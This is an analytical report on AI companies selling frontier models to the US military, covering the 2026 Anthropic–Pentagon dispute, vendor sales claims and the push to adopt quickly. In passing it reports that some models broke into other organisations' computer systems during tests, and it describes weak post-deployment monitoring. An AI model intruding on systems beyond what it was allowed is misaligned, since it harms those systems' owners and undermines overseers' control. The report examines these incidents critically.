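# Selling advanced AI to the military: how companies pitch it, why it is adopted fast, and how much trust and access to give it

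## Who sells advanced AI to defence bodies, and what they sell

Private companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) also sell it to defence ministries and intelligence agencies. The best-documented customer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. President Trump rebranded it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, although only Congress can officially change the name (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Four American companies won the Pentagon's main awards for such AI in July 2025: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

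### What the companies make

All four sell large language models. Developers train these models on massive amounts of data so that they can recognise patterns in language and produce humanlike replies, computer code or actions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the leader changes every month and maybe every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

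Several of the sellers are also pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed test for it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recalled that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with the stated purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A ministry that signs with such a company gets its current model, which the company treats as a step toward AGI. The company will release the next model when competition demands it, regardless of the military's schedule. Unlike a radio manufacturer, it may also have views on how its product should be used. Anthropic told a court that removing Claude's essential usage limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for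 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw the same limits as an attempt to gain a veto over military operations.

A frontier model has many uses, whereas a missile or a radar has a narrow purpose and a specification the buyer can check it against. Pentagon staff use ChatGPT for planning papers and travel forms on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models on unclassified work. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted that Claude analysed battlefield data inside the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and targeting.

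The behaviour of such a model comes out of training, rather than being written line by line like ordinary software, and its makers cannot fully predict it. A person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations said in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that finding out how a model will respond in some situations, and why, is harder than finding out whether a metal will withstand a given heat. Models also make different mistakes. According to Scientific American, operators who have spent months with Claude learn which prompts work poorly and which outputs need a second look, and after a switch they may keep checking for Claude's errors while the replacement makes different ones. Michael has said that the Pentagon's move from Claude to other models has "been great", that Maven users like the newer ChatGPT better, and that they find Grok much faster. Those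 are impressions of what users prefer, from the official who wrote the case against Anthropic, and they do not show how often each model is wrong.

Updating Claude also differs from patching ordinary software, which leaves most of the old program in place. According to the evidence before the California court, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations. A deployed model does not change between replacements.

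The maker's role in running the product after the sale depends on the version. With the commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect what the model does. A seller can also stay involved by sending staff. The Intercept found that OpenAI's amended agreement of February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in combatant commands.

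### Five terms

A *usage policy* is an AI company's rules on what customers may do with its model. The policy that covered Anthropic's Pentagon work in January 2026 was looser than its public one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it was binding only as a contract term.

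A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines a request, usually because its makers trained it to. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Refusals are separate from usage policies, so a model can comply with a request that the policy forbids or refuse one that the policy allows.

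An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. Officials use the word loosely. The War Department claimed in the spring of 2026 that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months, but in September an official with access to the portal told Vincent "I can't build agents" there. The department may count simple saved assistants as agents, or access may have varied between offices.

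*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model without the maker's help. Subscribers to a commercial service never receive the weights, but running a model on a closed network requires a copy of them on machines inside that network.

A *classified network* is a government computer network for secret material. The Pentagon grades the cloud services it uses by Impact Level (IL). IL5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 covers secret data. IL7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

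### Who controls what

A model usually reaches a soldier or analyst through several companies. For example, Anthropic offered one of its products for secret systems as "Claude within Palantir on AWS" (from the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*). Anthropic supplied the model, the data-analysis company Palantir supplied the surrounding software, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the computers.

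The model company decides how to train the model, which requests it should refuse and what the usage policy permits. How much control the company keeps after delivery was disputed for months. Early in 2026, one of Axios's sources doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude, while another insisted that it could. Firmer evidence emerged in court, where the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot read prompts on the Pentagon's systems, or access, alter or shut down a model deployed there. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless found in September 2026 that the company retained influence, because it trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The evidence and the ruling are compatible, because Anthropic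 shapes the model it delivers and each replacement, but cannot control the model in between.

Cloud providers help test new models and supply computers that meet the government's security rules. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reports that Google, which also makes models, gained IL6 accreditation for its cloud platform in June 2025. Microsoft had won approval some months earlier to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level. Even so, Axios reported early in 2026 that Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements for its IL6 and IL7 networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, the chip maker NVIDIA, the model developer Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

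Secure computing is scarce, which gives its suppliers some bargaining power. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to pay for data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The integrator builds the model into a system for a military task. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines separate data streams and intelligence for commanders, and identifies targets. The Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, drawing on Reuters, reports that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven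 a program of record by the end of September. That status brings stable long-term funding. Mazol put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of its war with Iran, but the figure does not show how many of the targets were mistakes.

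An integrator such as Palantir can change the model its software uses and keep the customer. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months before, and the number of Maven users doubled over the same year. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems that the military used to analyse data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This suggests that Palantir would be harder to remove than any of the companies whose models it uses.

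The central body on the government side is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads. It issued the July 2025 awards, and Feinberg's order transferred oversight of Maven to it from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The same order made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir. Michael negotiated by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that sells to the Pentagon therefore deals with several offices, and one office may sign a contract that another supervises.

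Users decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. For unclassified work, they can now choose from more models on GenAI.mil. Gemini was available first, after the portal launched in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. More than 1.3 million personnel had tried the portal within its first five months. In Maven, users' decisions can be lethal. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Even when a person approves a strike, they may have little time or information to question what the software proposes.

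### From the Google protest to the awards of 2025

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for labelling drone imagery. Google worked on it until 2018, when its engineers revolted against the use of AI to analyse drone footage and the company withdrew after what Axios calls a damaging internal fight. The project continued without Google, and Palantir developed the software that grew into today's system. According to Axios, fear of similar revolts may have influenced the firms negotiating with the Pentagon in early 2026.

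For some years afterwards, two leading developers' rules kept them out of much of this work. OpenAI's terms of service explicitly banned "military and warfare" use until January 2024. In 2025 Google reversed its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The Intercept treats both changes as a departure from the companies' public commitments to safety and global prosperity. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans answered that the company's tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defence, and that it still bans their use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A short list of exceptions had replaced a general ban, so the exact wording of the exceptions came to matter much more.

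In 2025 the Pentagon requested billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems, and in June it gave OpenAI a contract to develop prototypes. On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of up to $200 million each, though the companies were not guaranteed the full amount. The office wanted them to develop agentic workflows, which are tasks carried out by AI agents, for warfighting, intelligence and administration. It also said that the partnerships would improve the companies' understanding of national security needs. On the same day, xAI announced "Grok for Government", a set of products for any federal agency.

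### The 2026 dispute in five dates

The Pentagon soon wanted the right to use the models for anything the law allows, and Anthropic held out for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, give the main dates:

- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
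- 27 February: President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier.
- 9 March: Anthropic challenges the designation, by then formal under two statutes, in courts in California and Washington.
- 27 August: the California court rules the designation under one statute unlawful.
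- 25 September: the appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the other. Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposes on 18 November, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported.

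## Checking what the company claims

A ministry usually hears a company's reasons for buying well before it sees a contract. OpenAI published the fullest version of these reasons on 8 July 2026, in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. Anthropic, Google and xAI made shorter cases in July 2025, when they announced their Pentagon awards. Together, the companies make four claims: a rival state will get advanced AI first, the tool saves time now, much stronger systems are coming, and this company is the responsible supplier. They tend to present these claims together, but evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a pilot showing that a coding tool saves hours is not evidence of how far China has progressed.

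### A rival state will get there first

OpenAI argues that the balance of power could shift against democracy if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI while the United States and its allies go without it. Anthropic similarly wrote, when it announced its award, that democracies must keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse. Its chief executive was more forceful in February 2026, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries". xAI (2025) appealed to America's record of technological leadership without naming a rival.

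To judge this claim, a buyer would need to know what rival armed forces can already do with AI, how fast they are improving, and how much a particular purchase would change the balance. OpenAI's principles contain no evidence on these points, and Amodei offered a little. He wrote that Anthropic had shut down cyberattacks, sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, that tried to misuse Claude, and had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the party. The attacks suggest that Chinese state hackers find American models useful. The lost revenue, if the company's estimate is right, suggests that Amodei believes his argument. Neither is much evidence about the Chinese military's own AI. The Pentagon probably knows more about that than any seller does, so it should be able to check this claim against its own intelligence.

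Even if the claim is true, it does not support everything the sellers use it to argue for. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025) reports that Amodei also appealed to America's "competitive advantage" when Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, although much of the government's office work has little to do with military rivalry. OpenAI compares having advanced AI with having none, but the Pentagon has had four suppliers since July 2025. Fear of a rival is a reason to have some capable model, but not to favour one company over another.

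### The tool saves time now

The claim that AI saves time on routine tasks is the easiest to test. Google Cloud promoted Gemini on GenAI.mil for routine tasks such as summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails. When OpenAI (2025) announced its first Pentagon contract, it cited a Pennsylvania pilot in which state employees had reportedly cut the time they spent on routine tasks by about 105 minutes a day. The trade magazine Government Technology reported a saving of 95 minutes, based on participants' exit surveys. The difference is small and may come from different groups of employees. The larger problem is that employees were estimating their own savings.

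Bringing in an outside evaluator does not solve this. A university institute studied a three-month trial of ChatGPT at North Carolina's treasury department, Government Technology reported, but that study too relied on surveys. Users estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day at first and 30 to more than 60 by the end. The British government ran a larger trial of AI coding assistants, with more than 1,000 developers. Its press release, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, gave an estimated saving of 56 minutes a day. But the trial's own report warned that respondents may have overestimated the time saved because of optimism bias, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

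#### The Utah pilot

In early 2026, Utah's Division of Technology Services gave 34 developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for four weeks. The most detailed account of the pilot is *How Claude Code could help reshape Utah government*, an interview with two state officials that Anthropic paid Axios to run. When the pilot ended, the state asked the developers how much time they thought the tool had saved them. About 71% said at least 20 hours, and about 29% said more than 40. Anthropic cited the 71% figure again in October 2026, when it announced a discount agreement for government customers, and Business Today cautioned that nobody had independently verified the company's figures.

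Anthropic's article does not give the number of replies behind the 71% figure. If all 34 developers answered, 71% means 24 people, and the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 54% to 83%. That is compatible with anything from a slim majority to a large one among similar developers. If only 17 people had answered, 12 of them would also make 71%, and the interval would widen to about 47% to 87%.

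These intervals account only for chance in who took part. They are valid only if the participants resemble the developers who would use the tool later, and if people know how many hours they have saved. Neither Anthropic's article nor Government Technology's *An AI ‘Magic Moment’ Accelerates IT Development in Utah* mentions a comparison group or how the state picked the 34 participants. Nobody can tell how long the work would have taken without the tool unless similar developers do similar work without it. If the state picked enthusiasts, the figure is probably too high for other developers.

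Christian Napier, Utah's director of AI, also described the result as "a 25% time-reclaimed metric". Four weeks of full-time work is 160 hours, so 25% is 40 hours, and only 29% of the developers reported saving more than that. The 20 hours that most of them reported is 12.5%. Napier warned that developers can easily use these tools irresponsibly and build buggy software. A survey at the end of four weeks would miss most of the time later spent fixing it.

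Two companies did use comparison groups, with different results. Haulos, in *Results from Claude Code Pilot at Varjo*, compared colleagues who used Claude Code with their own earlier work and with colleagues outside the pilot. The users saved code changes more often and produced more code. At Wix, staff had assumed that developers using Cursor, another AI coding tool, were already making dramatic gains, but those developers' activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, was essentially flat. More code is not necessarily more useful software, and neither company was testing military work. Still, the Wix result is a good reason not to take a survey like Utah's at face value. Claude Code probably saved some of the Utah developers time, but nobody knows how much.

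#### From 100 hours to 15

A military example comes from Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. He told an industry summit on 6 November 2026 that an agent had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, as MeriTalk reported. His team built it in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, alongside soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division. Hetrick is not selling a model, and the people who do the work helped to design the tool, which makes the claim more credible than a vendor's brochure. But he was describing his own team's success, and MeriTalk gives no method for the figure. Anyone who wants to apply it elsewhere would first have to know:

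- What the task was, and how many times the team timed it with and without the agent. A single unusually slow run could account for much of the difference.
- Whether the hours are labour or elapsed time. Ten people working for ten hours also makes 100 hours.
- Whether the 15 hours include checking the agent's work. If checking takes another 30 hours, the saving drops from 85% to 55%.
- How many mistakes the soldiers made before, and how many get through now. In cyber defence, one missed intrusion could cost more than all the hours saved.
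- How often the task comes up, and how long the agent took to build. At 85 hours saved per run, a tool that took 850 hours to build pays for itself after ten runs.
- Whether a unit that had no part in building the agent gets the same result. Hetrick recruited the cyber officers who had worked with his team to promote it to others.

The same questions apply to a second tool he described, which cut a reporting process for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

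### Much stronger systems are coming

OpenAI's principles refer to AI systems becoming "eventually self-improving", and in its 2025 announcement the company offered government customers insight into what was coming next so that they could plan ahead. The argument is that models will get much better, and that a buyer that adopts today's models will be better prepared for later ones.

Independent tests of successive models would support the forecast of progress, as would a record of dated predictions that outsiders could score. OpenAI's principles include neither. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents are some evidence of growing ability, but they also suggest that the makers do not always foresee what their models will do.

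The case for adopting early is weaker. Staff training and secure computing should remain useful when a better model arrives. But operators who have learned one model's typical mistakes have to start again with its replacement, and a ministry that waits a year may get a better tool for the same effort. Fast progress is a good reason to learn how to use these systems, but not to build a critical operation around the current one.

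In his February statement, Amodei wrote that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. A buyer should generally give more weight to a seller's admission that its product is unfit for a job than to its predictions of future power, because the admission can cost it sales, and Anthropic did lose a customer over this one.

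### This company is the responsible supplier

Anthropic made this claim most directly, writing in its 2025 announcement that its safety testing, governance work and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. It did not compare Claude with competitors, which the word "uniquely" would require. OpenAI relies more on its stated limits. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) restates the three bans in OpenAI's Pentagon contract and describes how the company drew up its principles, with listening sessions for employees and an outside national security expert, David Kris, helping to run the process. xAI's announcement promised speed, custom models and engineers with security clearances, and did not mention safety.

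Good evidence for a company's claims would include independent tests, a full record of incidents, enforceable limits, and how the company behaves when keeping a promise is expensive. Anthropic has the best evidence of the last kind, because it gave up Pentagon work rather than drop its two exceptions. That shows it cared about those exceptions, but not that Claude makes fewer mistakes than ChatGPT or Gemini.

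The scope of OpenAI's limits depends heavily on their wording. The short version in its post rules out directing autonomous weapons. The full principles rule out systems that select and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but they add that appropriate human judgment does not require a person to decide every action the system takes. They also do not rule out uses related to targeting. OpenAI considers the two versions consistent, but a reader of the short one would probably expect a broader ban. The company had already revised one public assurance. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) defended OpenAI's Pentagon deal on 28 February, and an update two days later announced additional language on domestic surveillance. The Intercept quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling the deal "definitely rushed".

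A Pentagon award is also weak evidence that a company's AI is safe. Mathews (2025) noted in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI had most recently been in the news because its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. Task & Purpose found that Grok still appeared to be calling itself "MechaHitler" on the afternoon of the award, yet xAI's contract had the same $200 million ceiling as the others. The CDAO credited all four companies with pioneering efforts to address the risks of frontier AI but did not say what any of them had done. The ceiling is also a poor measure of the Pentagon's confidence, since the CDAO committed $1.9 million to OpenAI at signing, less than 1% of the maximum, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

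### How the companies reach the buyer

Companies hire people who know the military. Caroline Zier leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives in national security. She spent more than 15 years in defence policy and was most recently deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A former official can explain to engineers what the military needs and which promises it can keep, and also brings contacts and inside knowledge that smaller competitors may lack. There is no public evidence that Zier has used her contacts or knowledge improperly.

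Executives also move into the military without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit for senior technologists who serve as part-time advisers. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names the first four: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab. All four became lieutenant colonels. Three more executives joined in June 2026, by which time Weil had left OpenAI. Members sign up for eight years and serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

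OpenAI announced its first Pentagon contract three days after the Army was due to swear in Weil. The timing helps explain why defence analysts and others worried about officers with a financial stake in companies that sell to the military, but it does not show that he influenced the award, which came from the CDAO, not the Army. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said that members must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and have lawyers review each task. The law also bars them from choosing vendors.

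These rules address the most obvious risk, an executive steering a contract to their employer, but they may not address influence at an earlier stage. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with influencing strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Someone who helps the Army decide what it needs can affect later purchases without sitting on a selection panel. The legal reviews might catch this, but outsiders cannot check whether they do while the disclosures are confidential.

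Lobbying is harder to trace to military sales. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, co-founded Public First, a political group that lobbies for AI safety regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. He told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all" in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. His Army experience and his group's funding both matter in judging that remark. OpenAI also lobbies, and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A company may sincerely want such a law and also benefit if the law suits its products.

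Briefings are the most direct channel. Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies advise the Pentagon on its strategy for adopting AI and can present projections of future trends. The Intercept found that Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. The Pentagon therefore pays some of its suppliers to help it judge how strong its rivals are, what is coming next and how quickly to adopt AI, and the suppliers' sales case depends on the answers to those same questions.

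### Who should forecast the risks

The agreements also have the companies forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and favour risks that serve their interests, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Companies have an incentive to warn the Pentagon about an arms race, which is a reason to buy, rather than ordinary errors in their current products, which are a reason to wait. Khlaaf wants independent assessors to make these judgments because they can have life-or-death consequences and nobody elected the companies to make them.

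According to the contracts, frontier companies have "a clear vision of the next wave" of AI development, which can help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise. This is partly right, because only the developer can test a model before anyone outside has seen it, and a military that refused to listen would learn about new dangers later than it needed to. The companies also sometimes report embarrassing facts, as they did with the break-ins during testing. But Khlaaf cites those incidents as a reason to doubt that the companies are fit to design safeguards for others.

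Her argument is much stronger against letting a company decide how serious a risk is than against making it hand over what it knows. The Pentagon could require test results, incident reports and release plans from every developer, and then have people with no stake in the sale interpret them. But developers may know little about how the military uses their current models, even if they know their next ones better than anyone. According to The Intercept, when Amodei was asked whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

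The difficulty extends to the people who supervise the military. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announces an initiative to help oversight bodies develop the expertise and tools to oversee governments' use of AI. Many of those bodies probably need the help, but if most of their training comes from one supplier, they may learn to look for the problems that the supplier considers important.

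### Questions for the seller

A buyer can put most of these questions to a company before any technical testing begins:

- What did you measure, and what did you compare it with?
- Who took part, who chose them, and how many did not reply?
- Who paid for the study, and can we see the results that you left out?
- Does the time saved include checking the output and correcting mistakes?
- Did you use the same model, tools and kind of data that we would get?
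- What did you predict a year ago, and what happened? What result would prove your current forecast wrong?
- If we broke one of your limits on use, how would you find out, and what could you do about it?
- If everything you say is true, why should we buy from you and not a competitor, and why now?
- Who can check your answers without depending on you for money, access or their next job?

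## Recognising the pressures to adopt quickly

Much of the hurry in a defence sale comes from ministry leaders' orders, expiring budgets, introductory prices that end on a fixed date, and investors who expect the seller to grow. Some of these are good reasons to move fast, but others push a ministry to sign by a certain day whether or not the product is any good. When a buyer asks why it should sign now, the company will usually cite rivals or the next model instead.

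### The order to move fast

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January, Hegseth justified the Pentagon's haste by calling military AI a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He said the department could not keep working with models that were months or years old. He told the CDAO to arrange with AI companies to get their latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

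GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* described the 30 days as a mandate. The memo's wording is slightly looser. It requires the CDAO to set up a schedule that makes 30 days possible, so a model that arrives after 60 days does not clearly break a rule. The effect on purchasing could still be large, because a company that releases often and delivers quickly may now beat one that tests for longer. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly told contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that selection may shift toward how often a company updates its models, how they perform in use, and whether it accepts any lawful military use, which the memo also demands. Thirty days leaves little time for testing, especially when each new model completely replaces the old one.

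The memo also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including tests the Pentagon imposed on itself. The possible barriers Hegseth lists include data-sharing rules, contracting, hiring, testing and certification, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals a system needs before it runs on a military network). The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or to include anyone from outside the chain of command that wants the system fielded.

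Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up this board and also receives the monthly reports on the projects' speed. According to Holland & Knight, another memo of the same day put both the CDAO and the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center in an "ecosystem" under his leadership. One official is responsible for speed, for waiving the rules that reduce it, and for an organisation concerned with testing. This may speed up decisions, but it also means that a tester who wants more time has to ask the person whose record depends on finishing early.

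Deadlines and funding rules also encourage fast adoption. Each military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three AI projects. The CDAO ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding is to depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. Officials will review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. An office that waits a year for a better model could reasonably fear losing funding.

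Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a system does what people intend. He did not estimate either risk, and the balance probably differs a great deal between uses. The demand for speed applies both to GenAI.mil, where staff fill in travel forms, and to Agent Network, which develops agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Both are among the memo's seven leading projects.

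### The case for speed

Delay can also kill people. If a tool would help analysts notice an incoming attack sooner, or realise that a building on a target list is a school, then people die unnecessarily during every month spent on approvals. Those deaths are hard to see because nobody opens an inquiry into software that the military never fielded, whereas an inquiry can trace a bad strike to faulty software. Officials who expect blame only for fielding faulty software will tend to be too cautious, and a minister who wants good decisions may have to push hard against that tendency.

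Michael has argued that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". Adm. Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a defence forum in December 2025 that AI tools could achieve "decision superiority", meaning that commanders would decide faster and better than their opponents. The argument for adopting AI quickly is probably most convincing for cyber defence, because attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out, without following procurement rules. Anthropic says that a state government team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes, a task that usually takes two to three days. Business Today cautioned that nobody had independently verified this. If it is even roughly right, a year's delay would seriously weaken defenders.

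Ordinary procurement is also badly suited to products that change this quickly. If a ministry takes two years to choose, test and approve a model, its maker may have replaced it several times by then. The newer versions may be safer, because they may make fewer mistakes or resist manipulation better. Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work, so a small early trial can reveal problems that a longer laboratory test would miss.

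The military can buy software quickly and still hold a competition. The news site Observer reported that in September 2026 the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million for software to replace nine old ammunition-management systems, after a three-phase competition that took six weeks.

The officials have not offered a measurement of the harm delay has done so far, but a buyer can still compare the expected losses from waiting with those from fielding a tool too early. In an invented example, a tool would save 1,000 hours of work a month, and one more month of testing has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would take 50,000 hours to fix. The extra month would save 5,000 hours on average and lose 1,000, so the ministry should test. If the fault would take only 2,000 hours to fix, the extra month would save just 200 hours on average, so the ministry should field the tool and fix it later. In targeting,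 the potential losses from both delay and error are lives, and a mistake cannot be put right. A single 30-day target for every use is therefore likely to be too slow for some tools and much too fast for others.

### GenAI.mil and the missing Grok

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal is a test of how much a deadline set by senior leaders can achieve. The portal opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon be added. On 12 January 2026, three days after signing the memo, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that Grok "will go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

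Hegseth went ahead with the announcement even though Grok had just caused an international outcry by generating sexualised fake images of real people without their consent. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and that Britain's online safety watchdog announced an investigation on the day of the speech.

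Grok was added to the portal on 31 August, 231 days after the speech and seven months after the end of the month he had named. ChatGPT was added the same day. On launch day an unnamed official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". The dispute over Anthropic's two exceptions ended the plan to add Claude.

The seven-month delay suggests that an order to hurry is not enough to get a new supplier onto a military network. Both products, Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, had to obtain IL5 accreditation. If that was the slow step, the Pentagon kept an important check in place despite the rhetoric. Contract negotiations or second thoughts after the outcry could also explain some of the delay. The delay does not prove that the Pentagon missed its 30-day target, which applies to new models from companies that already have a delivery schedule. Checking that target would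 require the public release date of each model version and the date it reached military users. The age of the models cannot be determined from the product names.

The lesson for ministries outside the United States is to treat a date in an American speech as a statement of intent. A salesperson who warned in January 2026 that the Pentagon would have Grok within weeks, and that allies were falling behind, would have been wrong about the timing by most of a year.

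#### What the user numbers measure

GenAI.mil gained users quickly. Jake Glassman, a Pentagon official, reported more than 800,000 by 9 January, about a month after the launch. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports over 1.7 million by the end of August, out of more than 3 million personnel. Nearly as many people joined in the first month as in the following seven and a half months.

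These are counts of unique users, so the 1.7 million includes anyone who logged in once in December and never returned. The count also partly reflects obedience, because many users had little choice. Joint Base San Antonio described posters around the Pentagon and a launch-day email from Defence Secretary Hegseth that urged everyone to start using the tool. Hegseth also told staff to make it part of their work at once, and said that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*.

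The count matters beyond publicity because, under the memo, usage helps decide which systems get funding. The memo also asks for measures of mission impact, but impact is much harder to measure than logins, and officials who have to report every month will probably rely on the numbers they already have. Better evidence would include how many people return to the tool each week without a reminder, how often they discard its output, and whether they finish their work sooner.

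Having three suppliers on one portal relieves some of the pressure to adopt quickly. The Pentagon presented the August additions as a way of "eliminating vendor lock", and a department that already has Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok can wait before buying a fourth model.

### Budgets that expire

Public bodies often lose money they have not committed by the end of the financial year, and may get a smaller budget the next year. That gives an office with money left over near the end of the year a reason to buy something, even something it does not much want. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) tested this idea on US federal government purchases from 2004 to 2009.

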